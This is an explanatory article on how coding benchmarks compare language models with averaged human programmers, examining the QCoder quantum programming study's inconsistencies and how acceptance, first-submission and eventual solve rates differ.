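# Comparing language models with averaged human programmers on specialised benchmarks

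## What is compared when a model is set against the average programmer?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with an automatic way of scoring the answers. Researchers use such benchmarks to measure how well language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write programs. The results usually appear in a table with one row per model and a percentage in each row, and some tables add a row for people. *QCoder Benchmark* (Mikuriya, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) labels this row "Averaged Human", and OpenAI's model o3 scored above it on the paper's quantum programming problems. A reader could easily conclude from such a result that models outperform human programmers.

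The human figure in such a table is the human baseline, against which readers judge the model's score. If a model solves 80% of a benchmark's problems, the model may be very capable, or the problems may be easy. As *EvoCodeBench* (2026) points out, the percentage alone does not show whether the system is approaching, matching or exceeding typical human performance. But the human baseline is also a measurement, and it depends on choices about whom to measure and how.

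### One problem and four people

In an invented example, a program must read a list of whole numbers and print the second-largest value, counting repeated values once. For the list 3, 9, 4, the answer is 4. A quick solution is to sort the list in ascending order and print the second-to-last number. This works for 3, 9, 4, but for 7, 7, 2 it prints 7 instead of 2.

Programming contests catch this sort of mistake with an automatic judge, a program that runs each answer on a set of hidden tests and accepts it only if every output is right. The judge usually also limits time and memory, so a correct but very slow answer fails. *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, each with 10 to 17 hidden tests.

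Every program that a contestant sends to the judge is a submission. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022), contestants usually have about three hours to solve five to ten problems, and after each submission they learn whether it passed, but not necessarily why it failed. Wrong submissions are penalised. Contestants also get a few example tests to run themselves, and they often debug a program many times before submitting it, so the first submission is rarely the first version they wrote.

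Suppose four people attempt the problem of finding the second-largest value. Ana's first submission passes. Ben forgets about repeated values in his first submission, notices the mistake, and passes with his second. Chloe passes with her fourth. Dev submits three wrong programs and gives up. The judge has now run ten submissions and accepted three.

The programmers' acceptance rate (accepted submissions divided by all submissions) is 3 out of 10, or 30%. Their first-submission rate (the share whose first submission passed) is 1 out of 4, or 25%. Their eventual solve rate (the share who passed on any submission) is 3 out of 4, or 75%.

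A model's programs can go through the same judge. A researcher gives the model each problem statement and runs the program it returns on the hidden tests. A run is one pass through all the problems in the benchmark, and the model's success rate for that run is the share of problems whose tests it passed. Some researchers collect several attempts at each problem and report the share of attempts that passed, which is also a success rate. Models commonly generate text partly at random, so a second run can produce different programs and a different rate.

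If half of a model's attempts at the second-largest problem pass, its 50% pass rate is above the human acceptance rate and the first-submission rate, but well below the share of people who eventually solved the problem. Whether the model outperforms these four people therefore depends on which human rate it is compared with.

All of these rates depend on the judge. If the tests are too loose, wrong programs pass. Li and colleagues estimated that 30% to 60% of passing programs were wrong in earlier contest datasets, compared with 4% in their own, for which they generated extra tests. If the tests are too strict, programs that do what the problem asked fail. In *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap*, Seefried, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found this in their own quantum coding benchmark, where the judge checked quantities that the problem statements never specified. When they removed those checks on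 one topic, the share of attempts that passed for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, rose from 0% to 94.1% with no change to its programs. A comparison between people and models doesn't mean much unless both face the same tests.

### Four choices

Anyone who writes that a model beats the average programmer has settled four questions, or has let the data settle them:

1. Which people are in the comparison?
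2. What do the researchers average?
3. How many attempts does each side get?
4. Which run of the model do they report?

The human pool is the set of people whose work goes into the baseline. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev had decided to enter a contest, which most programmers never do. Li and colleagues describe contest entrants as a self-selected subset of programmers. Another pool might consist of students on a teaching website, or of professionals with years of practice, and "average" would refer to a different person in each.

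The method of averaging can change the comparison even when the pool of programmers stays the same. An average over submissions gives Dev three times Ana's weight, because Dev sent three programs and Ana sent one. The choice between mean and median also matters. *COMPASS* (Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues, 2025) draws on 393,150 human submissions to 50 contest problems from the testing company Codility. The mean human score on each problem, averaged over the 50 problems, was 23.31%. The median, averaged the same way, was 9.35%, since most scores were low and a minority of high ones pulled the mean up. A model that scored 15% would be below the mean but above the median.

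The number of attempts allowed can change a score considerably. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that their model Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had a hundred attempts at each and needed only one to succeed. Researchers write such results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. People in contests also get several attempts, but they learn from each rejection, while a model making independent attempts does not.

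A researcher may run the model only once, or run it several times and report either the best result or the mean. On a benchmark of 50 problems, a model that happens to solve two more in one run than in another scores four percentage points higher.

The four choices can be seen in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (Alarifi and Alam, 2026), which compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly contest for secondary-school students, on three problems from different years. The human pool for each problem was everyone who competed that year, between 334 and 366 people, with a separate baseline for the gold medallists. Alarifi and Alam averaged scores out of 100, which allow part marks. Contestants could submit up to 50 programs per problem, saw results after each, and kept their best result on every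 part of the problem. GPT-5.5 had one submission per response and no feedback, and its scores were averaged over 81 responses per problem. It scored above the average contestant on one problem and below on the other two, and it stayed below the gold medallists on all three. Alarifi and Alam offer the human scores as descriptive context, which seems right given how different the conditions were.

### Where human baselines come from

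The easiest source of a human baseline is an archive of past submissions. Contest websites keep the programs people send them, and a researcher with permission can turn these into a baseline without recruiting any programmers. The QCoder and COMPASS baselines were both made this way. *CodeGolf Bench* (2026) does the same for code golf, the game of writing the shortest program that does a given job. It takes the human solutions to each problem from the site code.golf and calculates the model's percentile among them. *EvoCodeBench* relies on LeetCode, a practice site that tells users what fraction of human solutions their accepted program beats in speed and in memory use. Percentiles like these leave out people who never got a program accepted, since they have no result, such as a running time, to compare.

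Researchers can also recruit people and watch them work, which is expensive but lets the researchers control who takes part and under what conditions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the evaluation organisation METR, used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The participants were skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. Even so, 21 of the 169 tasks had no human attempt, and for those the researchers used their own estimates.

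*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) recruited 24 experts to design machine-learning experiments for eight tasks, with at least two experts on each. Each expert was paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and people and models had the same computing budget and the same AI assistant to write the code. The baseline is the best human attempt at each task. An average would have been unreliable with only about three people per task. The strongest model beat the baseline at roughly a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt.

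A third kind of baseline is a single reference solution for each problem, written by an expert, against which researchers measure other programs. Meaden and colleagues based their time limits on efficient expert solutions. A reference solution shows what a skilled person can achieve with care, but not how many people would manage it. *PerfArena* (2026) ranks models by how well their code performs in several programming languages, and its researchers found no human solutions that suited all their problems. One collection had solutions only in Python, and many of the programs in another had been tuned to particular hardware. The researchers instead used the best solution from any of the models as the reference, so the scores don't compare models with human programmers.

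In live contests, the model works on new problems at the same time as people. Li and colleagues call this an unbiased evaluation, but one that adds considerable complexity and does not give a stable benchmark, because each contest has different problems and entrants. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports on a system that attempted the IOI 2026 problems during the contest, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4 points out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27. This comparison uses the top contestant as the baseline rather than the average one.

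In specialised fields such as quantum programming, researchers often use archived submissions for the human side of the comparison, mostly because experts are few and their time is expensive. *Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?* (2025) discusses this problem in software engineering, where specialists may be available for only a few hours a week. If thirty specialists each spent one hour on each of fifty problems, the work would take 1,500 hours, not counting the time needed to check the results. A contest site in the same field may already hold comparable submissions, which people wrote for their own reasons. However, researchers who use these submissions cannot control who entered, how long they worked, what help they used or how hard they tried.

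### How the human row got into the table

Early coding benchmarks had no human baseline. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues built to test Codex in 2021, has 164 handwritten Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They compared Codex with other language models and with a commercial autocomplete tool. In their survey of earlier benchmarks, Mikuriya and colleagues list both HumanEval and MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, as having no human submissions. This probably mattered little at the time, because GPT-3, the best-known language model of the day, solved none of the 164 problems, and it was easy to guess that programmers would do better.

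In 2022, Li and colleagues compared their model AlphaCode with human competitors on the site Codeforces. They simulated its entry in ten contests held in December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants, allowing at most ten submissions per problem. On average it placed in the top 54.3%, meaning that slightly more than half of the entrants did better. They also estimated its Codeforces rating, which put it in the top 28% of users who had entered at least one contest in the previous six months. AlphaCode thus placed slightly below the middle of contest entrants but was rated above most recent users, probably because stronger competitors enter more often, as Li and colleagues suggest, and so make up a larger share of entrants than of users.

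Placement of this kind is still in use. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) inserts a model into the official scoreboards of seven contests as if it were one more team, and scores it from 0.0 for last place to 1.0 for first, with 0.5 for the median. This requires the whole scoreboard. A single average is easier to report, and in 2024 Shi and colleagues listed a "Human Average" of 35.83% beneath GPT-4's 8.7%, explaining in the caption only that they had estimated it from past contest performance.

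In that table, humans led by a comfortable margin. By July 2026, AI systems had beaten every human finalist in both divisions of an elite contest, the AtCoder World Tour Finals, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Models' ability to program is therefore no longer in doubt, and the open question is how much we can conclude from an average.

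## What did the QCoder quantum programming study find?

QCoder is an online contest, started in Japan in 2024, in which people write programs for quantum computers. Mikuriya and colleagues made a benchmark from its problems and published results for five language models in October 2025. The strongest model, o3, solved 65.52% of the problems with one attempt at each, while the human programs had an average success rate of 39.98%. This lead of more than 25 percentage points is hard to interpret because the paper is unclear about which human programs went into the average, and some of its figures are inconsistent.

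### A problem from the contest

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a combination of the two, called a superposition, but measuring it gives either 0 or 1. Measuring two qubits gives one of four results: 00, 01, 10 or 11. Each result has an amplitude, a number whose squared size is the probability of getting that result. The four amplitudes together make up the state of the pair.

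In QPC001-A4, a problem from the first contest, both qubits start at 0. The program must bring them into a state where a measurement can give 00, 10 or 01, but never 11. In the usual notation, the target is

|ψ⟩ = a₀|00⟩ + a₁|10⟩ + a₂|01⟩

where |00⟩ is the state that always gives 00, and so on. The amplitudes a₀, a₁ and a₂ can have any values except zero, so the three results need not be equally likely.

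A program changes the state by applying gates, which are basic operations on one or more qubits, and a sequence of gates is a circuit. Contestants write Python code with Qiskit, a free library developed by IBM, and for most problems the program must return a circuit. The reference solution to QPC001-A4 has three gates:

1. A Hadamard gate on the first qubit (the left digit) splits the starting state evenly between 00 and 10.
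2. A controlled Hadamard gate does the same to the second qubit, but only where the first qubit is 1. The 00 part stays as it is, and the 10 part splits evenly into 10 and 11.
3. A controlled-X gate flips the first qubit where the second is 1, which turns 11 into 01.

The final state is |00⟩/√2 + |10⟩/2 + |01⟩/2. A measurement gives 00 half the time, 10 a quarter of the time and 01 a quarter of the time.

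The depth of a circuit is the number of steps it takes when gates on separate qubits can run at the same time. All three gates here use the first qubit, so they have to run one after another, and the depth is 3. On real quantum computers, errors build up as a circuit runs, so a deep circuit may output noise.

A depth limit can make an easy problem hard. *量子プログラミングコンテスト QCoder* (2024), by the contest's organisers 雪吉, 高田 and colleagues, gives an example from August 2024. The program receives a number n between 2 and 15 and must put n qubits into an equal superposition of "all 0" and "all 1", with a minus sign between the two parts. The depth must not exceed 6.

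The obvious method is to prepare the first qubit with two gates, then use it to link in the others one at a time with controlled-X gates. With 15 qubits this takes 14 more steps, for a depth of 16. But a qubit that is already linked can link in another, so the number of linked qubits can double at each step, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and then all 15. These four steps and the two for the first qubit give a depth of exactly 6. During the contest, 56 of the 122 participants (about 46%) eventually solved the problem. Researchers had published a method for it only in 2019, and the organisers think most of the 56 worked out their own, since few submissions matched the published one.

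### Four checks

The benchmark's judge runs each program with a simulator, software that calculates on an ordinary computer what a quantum computer would do. It makes four checks:

1. The Python code runs without an error.
2. The circuit uses only allowed gates.
3. The circuit's depth is within the limit.
4. The final state is correct.

A program succeeds only if it passes all four checks. Mikuriya and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts at QPC001-A4 by DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first program used Qiskit's "initialize" instruction, which sets qubits directly to a requested state, so the programmer doesn't have to work out the gates. The program failed the second check because "initialize" is not on the list of allowed gates.

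DeepSeek-R1 then received the error message and wrote another program. This one passed the first three checks but prepared the wrong state. It rotated the second qubit where the first was 1 instead of 0, so a measurement could give 11 but never 01. The third program added two gates that reversed the condition, and it passed. Its circuit has four gates instead of three and makes 00, 10 and 01 equally likely, which the problem allows.

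Refinement means revising a failed program after feedback from the judge. Without refinement, only the first program counts, so DeepSeek-R1 would have failed this problem.

For the fourth check, the contest's own judge compares the amplitudes of the final state with the expected ones. This takes much less computation than comparing whole circuits. A state of 15 qubits has 32,768 amplitudes, while a full description of a 15-qubit circuit is a table of about a billion numbers. However, 雪吉 and colleagues point out that one starting state may not be enough to show that a circuit is right, so the judge needs to test several.

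### Where the human programs come from

People enter QCoder's timed contests as individuals. Each problem is worth points, and a live ranking shows which problems each person has solved.

Each main problem on QCoder is a series of up to about ten linked sub-problems of rising difficulty, whereas the problems in most programming contests are unrelated. Contestants need to reuse code from the earlier sub-problems in the later ones. For example, QPC001-A4 is the fourth part of problem A in the first contest. In the first part, QPC001-A1, contestants must put a single qubit in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, which takes one Hadamard gate. The reference solution to A4 begins with the same gate. The organisers chose this format so that people with no background in the subject could work up to complicated circuits.

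The contests are still not easy. Of the 45 participants who answered a survey after the August 2024 contest, 29 rated it difficult or very difficult, and none rated it easy.

The format also makes the benchmark's problems depend on one another, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated problems would. Solving the third part of a series gives someone much of the code for the fourth, and someone who gets stuck on the third may never submit anything for the fourth.

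When a contest ends, the organisers publish solutions with detailed explanations, and everyone can read the programs that other people submitted. Companies may collect this material from the internet to train language models. 雪吉 and colleagues still expected models to be at a disadvantage in quantum programming, because there is much less quantum code than ordinary code to train on. They also considered banning contestants from using AI but concluded that a ban would be hard to enforce online, so some of the human programs may have been written with the help of a language model.

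Four of the organisers later co-wrote the benchmark paper, and the platform gave permission to use the submissions. The benchmark has 58 problems with about 30 human programs for each, or roughly 1,700 in total. Each program also has about 20 earlier versions, which show how its author developed it.

### Results with one attempt per problem

| | Success rate without refinement | Problems solved, out of 58 |
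|---|---|---|
| o3 | 65.52% | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 29.31% | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.97% | 11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.34% | 6 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | 10.34% | 6 |
| Averaged human | 39.98% | – |

The paper gives only percentages. Each model's rate corresponds to a whole number of the 58 problems, but the human rate of 39.98% corresponds to 23.2 problems because it is an average over many programs per problem, not one person's score.

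The top two models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The DeepSeek model in the table is a smaller one trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model, and GPT-3.5-turbo was already old in 2025. Only o3 scored above the human average, so the finding that models outperform contestants at quantum programming applies to just one of the five. The other four scored at least ten percentage points below that average.

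Mikuriya and colleagues also recorded why programs failed. The last column below is not in their table and adds up each row.

| | Success | Runtime error | Too deep | Wrong state | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 65.52% | 0.00% | 1.72% | 18.97% | 86.21% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.97% | 17.24% | 5.17% | 53.45% | 94.83% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.34% | 36.21% | 12.06% | 31.03% | 89.64% |
| Averaged human | 39.98% | 27.40% | 10.03% | 24.69% | 102.10% |

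None of o3's programs crashed. One was too deep, 11 produced the wrong state and 38 succeeded, which leaves eight problems unaccounted for. The judge also checks for forbidden gates, but the table has no column for them, so these eight programs probably failed that check. If so, o3 broke the gate rules far more often than the depth limit.

The human programs failed differently, with more than a quarter of them crashing. These crashes account for most of the gap between people and o3. The rates of wrong states are much closer, at 24.69% for people and 18.97% for o3. Excluding the programs that crashed raises the human success rate from 39.98% to about 55%, while o3's stays at 65.52%, so its lead shrinks from 25 points to about ten.

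Mikuriya and colleagues may be right that o3's lower rate of wrong states is a sign that it understood the tasks better, but the larger difference is that its Qiskit code ran at the first attempt. Writing code that runs is useful but less impressive than understanding quantum states, because a person who sees an error message can often fix the mistake quickly. The paper describes missing import lines, a common cause of crashes in the models' programs, as easy for people to repair.

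Some of the human crashes may not be the contestants' fault. 雪吉 and colleagues warn that Qiskit often changes in ways that break older programs. If the benchmark's judge used a later version of Qiskit than the contest did, a program that worked during the contest could crash in the benchmark.

### Inconsistencies in the paper

The most serious problem is that Mikuriya and colleagues list the human average under "without code refinements", beside the models' first attempts, even though they describe the human programs as final versions that the programmers reached after many edits.

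The two descriptions can't both be right in the same sense. If the 39.98% is an average over final versions, o3 did better in a single attempt than people who had plenty of chances to correct their mistakes, which would be a strong result. If it is an average over first versions, o3 only beat early drafts, many of which people later fixed. The 27.40% crash rate fits early drafts better, since few people would edit a program twenty times and leave it unable to run. But contestants who gave up or ran out of time would also leave broken final versions, so the crash rate doesn't settle the question.

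The human row of the failure table also can't be right, because its shares add up to 102.1%. Each program either succeeds or fails at one of the checks, so the total should be 100%, or less if a column is missing. The total also leaves no room for failures from forbidden gates. Rounding to two decimal places could explain only a few hundredths of a point. The researchers may have counted some programs under two kinds of failure, or averaged the columns over slightly different sets of programs. The error is small compared with o3's lead, but it suggests that the human row was computed differently from the model rows, whose totals never exceed 100%.

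The abstract also misnames a model. To show how hard the benchmark is, it says that "even advanced models like GPT-4o" reach only about 18.97%, but in the tables this score belongs to GPT-4o-mini. That model is much smaller, so its low score is weaker evidence of difficulty. The abstract also places o3's "up to 78%" next to the same human average of 39.98%, although o3 reached that score only with refinement.

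Mikuriya and colleagues also contradict their tables when they write that both open models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, scored lower than all the proprietary ones. In the tables, the DeepSeek model solved 17 problems, compared with 11 for GPT-4o-mini and 6 for GPT-3.5-turbo, and the Qwen model tied with GPT-3.5-turbo.

The paper also reports no repeated runs or margins of error, so readers can't tell how many of its 38 successes o3 would repeat in a second run. Each problem is worth 1.72 percentage points.

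None of this changed when the paper appeared in the proceedings of the International Natural Language Generation Conference, held in Hanoi in October 2025. The abstract in the official record still names GPT-4o, as did the project page of Mikuriya and colleagues in November 2025, and neither page listed a correction. Other researchers could clear up most of these questions by recalculating the averages from the submissions. In the abstract, the researchers announce the release of the dataset, but in the ethics section they write that it is not yet public and that they plan to make it available for academic use.

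### Quantum programming in 2026

The models in the QCoder paper are no longer among the leading ones, and later studies have tested newer models on larger benchmarks. For *Qiskit QuantumKatas*, IBM researchers Cruz-Benito and Faro (2026) translated 350 exercises into Qiskit from a set Microsoft had written to teach quantum programming in its language, Q#. AI agents wrote the first drafts, and the researchers then reviewed every exercise and substantially revised about 30% of them. All 350 reference solutions pass their tests.

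Cruz-Benito and Faro gave the exercises to 16 models with seven different prompts. Some prompts contained only instructions, some added one, three or five solved examples, and one asked the model to reason step by step before writing code. With each model's best prompt, scores ranged from 32.3% of exercises solved (Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model) to 83.1% (OpenAI's GPT-5.5). Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results slightly inflates the scores, and GPT-5.5 averaged 80.8% across all seven. Cruz-Benito and Faro ran each combination of model and prompt only once, and they advise against reading much into small differences in rank. Claude Opus 4.7, second with 80.9%, is not clearly worse than GPT-5.5.

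The models were good at writing well-known algorithms. On exercises about Simon's algorithm, a standard textbook example, 82.1% of attempts succeeded. The models were much worse at translating an ordinary problem into a form a quantum algorithm can use. In the hardest category, where the program must express a logic puzzle as a circuit and then search for a solution, 34.4% of attempts succeeded.

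The order of the exercises in Microsoft's course roughly reflects what teachers consider difficult for people, but the models' success rates did not always follow it. Exercises on measuring qubits come early in the course, yet only 40.3% of attempts at them succeeded. The highest success rate, 85.4%, was on circuits with particular mathematical patterns, a category that counts as advanced. A model and a person with the same average could therefore be good at quite different things.

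Cruz-Benito and Faro include no human baseline. GPT-5.5's 83.1% can't be compared with the human average of 39.98% from QCoder, because people there worked on different problems under a time limit.

These benchmarks partly measure knowledge of a particular library. *QuanBench+* (2026) has matching tasks in three libraries, Qiskit, Cirq and PennyLane. On the first attempt, GPT-5.1 solved 57.1% of the tasks in Qiskit but 42.9% in PennyLane. After feedback on its errors, it reached 83.3% in Qiskit.

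Seefried and colleagues, who studied several quantum benchmarks, found a similar effect with Qiskit HumanEval, a set of 151 short tasks. In the standard version, the model receives the program's opening lines, including the one that loads Qiskit, and 98.7% of GPT-6 Astra's attempts passed. In the hard version, the model has to write these lines itself, and 63.8% passed. One failed program, by Claude Opus 4.6, was written for Cirq, so the Qiskit tests could not run it.

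They also tried newer models on QCoder. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed on 43.0% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra on 32.8%. Taken at face value, these scores make GPT-6 Astra worse than the average contest submission and half as good as o3, a much older model. This is hard to believe, because GPT-6 Astra does so well on Qiskit HumanEval and the two sets of QCoder scores come from very different procedures.

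Seefried and colleagues used 67 QCoder problems instead of 58. They had no tests to run the programs on, so they used another language model to grade each program as correct or incorrect. The grading was inconsistent, and the same correct program for swapping two qubits passed once and failed once. The models also made five attempts at each problem and were shown their previous attempts before each new one, which was meant to make the programs more varied. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each solved 45 of the 67 problems within five attempts.

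The limit on answer length also had a large effect. GPT-5 scored 7.8%, but 63% of its answers contained no program. It could produce at most 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per answer, and it seems to have used them up on reasoning before it reached the code. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 produced no usable code under this limit, so the researchers raised it to 32,768 tokens for those two models. They did not rerun GPT-5 with the higher limit or test any human programs with the new judge.

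## What does an average over human submissions measure?

The acceptance rate is the number of accepted submissions divided by the number of all submissions, while the first-submission rate and the eventual solve rate use the number of people as the denominator. The three rates can differ widely even for the same people and the same problem.

In a hypothetical example, ten people try one problem. Four solve it on their first submission, four solve it on their fifth, and two give up after ten submissions each.

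| | People | Submissions each | All submissions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve it at once | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Solve it on the fifth submission | 4 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Never solve it | 2 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | – | 44 | 8 |

The acceptance rate is 18% (8 of 44 submissions), the first-submission rate is 40% (4 of 10 people) and the eventual solve rate is 80% (8 of 10 people). Any of these could appear in a table as the human average. The 39.98% that Mikuriya and colleagues report for QCoder could be any of the three kinds of rate, depending on which versions of each program they counted.

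If everyone stops once a program passes, the acceptance rate equals the eventual solve rate divided by the average number of submissions per person. Here that is 80% ÷ 4.4, or 18%. The acceptance rate therefore depends on persistence as well as skill. If the two unsuccessful people had given up after one submission each, the acceptance rate would have been 31% (8 of 26). If they had made twenty submissions each, it would have been 12.5% (8 of 64). The other two rates would have stayed the same.

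Real contests can show gaps of this size. According to *traP 作問ハッカソンコンテスト 002(day1) 統計*, a statistics page from the Japanese contest site yukicoder, 105 people submitted programs for a problem called Shrinkage, and 75 of them (71%) solved it. The average number of tries was 3.66. If people stopped submitting once they had solved the problem, at most about a quarter of the submissions passed, whether that average covers everyone or only those who succeeded.

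### Which rate matches a single attempt?

If a model makes many separate attempts at the ten-person problem without feedback and 30% pass, its pass rate is higher than the human acceptance rate but lower than the other two rates.

The first-submission rate is the closest match for a single attempt, because each person contributes one program and has not yet seen the judge's verdict on an earlier one. The match is imperfect because people can test a program themselves before submitting it.

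The acceptance rate is a poor match because it gives most weight to the people who struggled. In the example, 40 of the 44 submissions come from the six people who got the problem wrong the first time. The four who solved it on their first try are 40% of the people but sent only 9% of the submissions. The acceptance rate is still useful for estimating how many programs sent to a judge will fail, or as a rough measure of a problem's difficulty.

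The eventual solve rate shows how many people can solve the problem when they have time to correct their mistakes. A fair comparison would give the model a chance to correct its mistakes too.

If people stop once they succeed, neither the acceptance rate nor the first-submission rate can be higher than the eventual solve rate. A model that beats the eventual solve rate in a single attempt therefore beats all three, and a model that falls below the acceptance rate also falls below the eventual solve rate. Either the acceptance rate or the first-submission rate can be the higher of the two. For example, if all ten people had passed on their second submission, the acceptance rate would have been 50% and the first-submission rate 0%.

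### Averaging over several problems

There are two common ways to combine results across a benchmark's problems. One is to calculate a rate for each problem and take the mean, so that every problem counts equally. The other is to pool all the people or submissions and calculate a single rate, so that popular problems count more. The yukicoder figures for five problems in the same contest, which include submissions made after it ended, show the difference.

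| Problem | People who submitted | People who solved it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | 105 | 75 | 71% |
| A replace B replace C | 122 | 118 | 97% |
| Colorful Vertices and Cheapest Paths | 103 | 99 | 96% |
| Rectangle Grid Game | 49 | 49 | 100% |
| Center of Three Points in Lp Norm | 15 | 5 | 33% |

The mean of the five shares is 79.5%. Pooling gives 346 successes out of 394, or 87.8%. The last problem, which most of the people who tried it failed to solve, has a fifth of the weight in the first average but less than 4% in the second. A model with a success rate of 84% on these problems would be above the first human average and below the second.

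A model's success rate on a benchmark normally weights every problem equally, so the human baseline should too. This may matter for QCoder, whose benchmark has about 30 human programs per problem on average. The number probably varies a good deal between problems, since 56 people solved problem A5 of the second contest.

### Who counts as a participant?

Even for one problem, the eventual solve rate depends on whether the denominator includes people who never tried it. According to the technical report by 雪吉 and colleagues, 56 of 122 participants (46%) solved problem A5, the superposition problem with a depth limit of 6. In a later project report, they write that 183 people took part in the same contest, held on 18 August 2024. With that denominator, the rate is 31%.

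Neither report defines "participant" or explains the difference. The larger figure may include everyone who signed up, and the smaller one only those who submitted a program during the contest, but this is a guess. The organisers say the 56 solved the problem during the contest, so late solutions are not the cause.

A third possible denominator is the number of people who submitted at least one program for A5, but neither report gives this number. Some contestants probably got stuck earlier in the series and never reached A5. If 80 people tried it, for example, 70% of them succeeded.

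Leaving out the people who never tried a problem probably makes the human success rate too high, because many of them would have failed. Counting them all as failures probably makes it too low, because some ran out of time or never turned up. A model has to attempt every problem in a benchmark, so the closest human comparison would be with people who had to do the same, but contest archives rarely have records of such people.

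### People choose their problems

Contestants who skip a problem because they don't expect to solve it aren't counted in its statistics. This self-selection can make a hard problem look easy. In the yukicoder figures, everyone who submitted a program for Rectangle Grid Game solved it, compared with 71% for Shrinkage. But fewer than half as many people tried Rectangle Grid Game as Shrinkage, and they may have been the stronger contestants.

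At least 122 people submitted something for one of the five problems. As a share of those 122, 61% solved Shrinkage and 40% solved Rectangle Grid Game, so the order of the two problems reverses. If more than 122 people took part, both shares are lower, but Shrinkage's is still higher.

An average over several problems may not describe any fixed group of people, because one problem's success rate may come from nearly everyone in the contest and another's from a dozen specialists. Contestants differ a great deal in skill, so the average can change depending on who attempts each problem, even if nobody has become better or worse at programming.

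Pooling submissions can also reverse a comparison between a model and people. In the following invented example, the model makes 20 attempts at each of two problems, and people submit four times as many programs for the hard problem as for the easy one.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19 of 20 accepted (95%) | 32 of 80 accepted (40%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |
| Model | 18 of 20 accepted (90%) | 6 of 20 accepted (30%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

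People do better than the model on both problems, but the model has the higher pooled rate. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the combined data. It happens here because 80% of the human submissions are for the hard problem, compared with half of the model's attempts.

Averaging the two problems' rates gives 67.5% for people and 60% for the model, which restores the right order. But it does not remove self-selection within each problem. If only the best contestants tried the hard problem, the 40% still reflects only their results.

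### Comparisons with LeetCode's acceptance rates

Each LeetCode problem has an acceptance rate, which is the share of submissions that have passed since the problem was published. This rate is an easy human baseline to use. In *Unmasking the giant*, Arefin, Heya and colleagues (2023) gave 723 LeetCode problems to ChatGPT, once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4, and recorded whether each program passed. They used the acceptance rate as their human figure because LeetCode did not publish results for individual people. They therefore compared a model's single-attempt pass rate with a human acceptance rate.

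GPT-4 solved 66.79% of the algorithm problems that were online before ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021, and the human acceptance rate on those problems was 49.39%. It solved 23.12% of the newer ones, where the human rate was 44.02%.

GPT-4's lead on the older problems doesn't show that it did better than most people who tried them. If users sent two submissions per problem on average and stopped when they succeeded, an acceptance rate of 49% would mean that about 98% of them eventually solved the problem. The human lead on the newer problems is more convincing, since a model that scores below the acceptance rate should be even further below the eventual solve rate.

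LeetCode's acceptance rates may be too high as well as too low. *Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code* (Hou and Ji, 2024) points out that the rates cover all past submissions, many of which may be copies of published solutions. If thousands of people paste in a known answer, the acceptance rate rises, but their submissions are not evidence of how well they program.

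Arefin and colleagues also found that GPT-4's performance declined more than people's as problems got harder. On newer problems, GPT-4's success rate fell from as high as 75% on easy problems to as low as 0% on hard ones, while the human acceptance rate fell from 69.81% to 33.62%. The smaller human decline could partly reflect self-selection, because weaker programmers may practise on easy problems and skip the hard ones, while GPT-4 had to attempt every problem.

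The choice of human rate often no longer matters on problems of this kind, because models have since improved so much. In *PerfArena*, from November 2026, each model attempted 33 hard LeetCode problems in seven programming languages. The judge accepted 99% of GPT-6 Astra's solutions and 97% of Claude Opus 5.5's, and 99% is above almost any plausible human rate. The choice can still matter for a smaller model such as gpt-5.4-mini, whose 73% could be above the human acceptance rate but below the eventual solve rate.

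### Contest rankings

Hou and Ji calculated where models would have ranked in past contests on LeetCode and another practice site, GeeksforGeeks, instead of using acceptance rates. GPT-4 had up to five attempts at each problem, with error messages after failures. It ranked above the 85th percentile of participants in 21 of 26 contests.

A contest ranking counts each person once, however many wrong programs they submit. But rank depends on speed as well as correctness. LeetCode ranks people by score and breaks ties by time, adding five minutes for each failed submission. Hou and Ji assumed that each of the model's attempts took one minute, so a problem it solved on its third attempt added 13 minutes to its time. A person who solved the same problems in an hour would rank below the model.

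The denominator also differs between the two sites. GeeksforGeeks keeps no record of people who scored zero, so a percentile there counts only people who solved something. If 1,000 people score points and another 500 score none, a model in 300th place is ahead of about 70% of the recorded participants but about 80% of everyone who tried.

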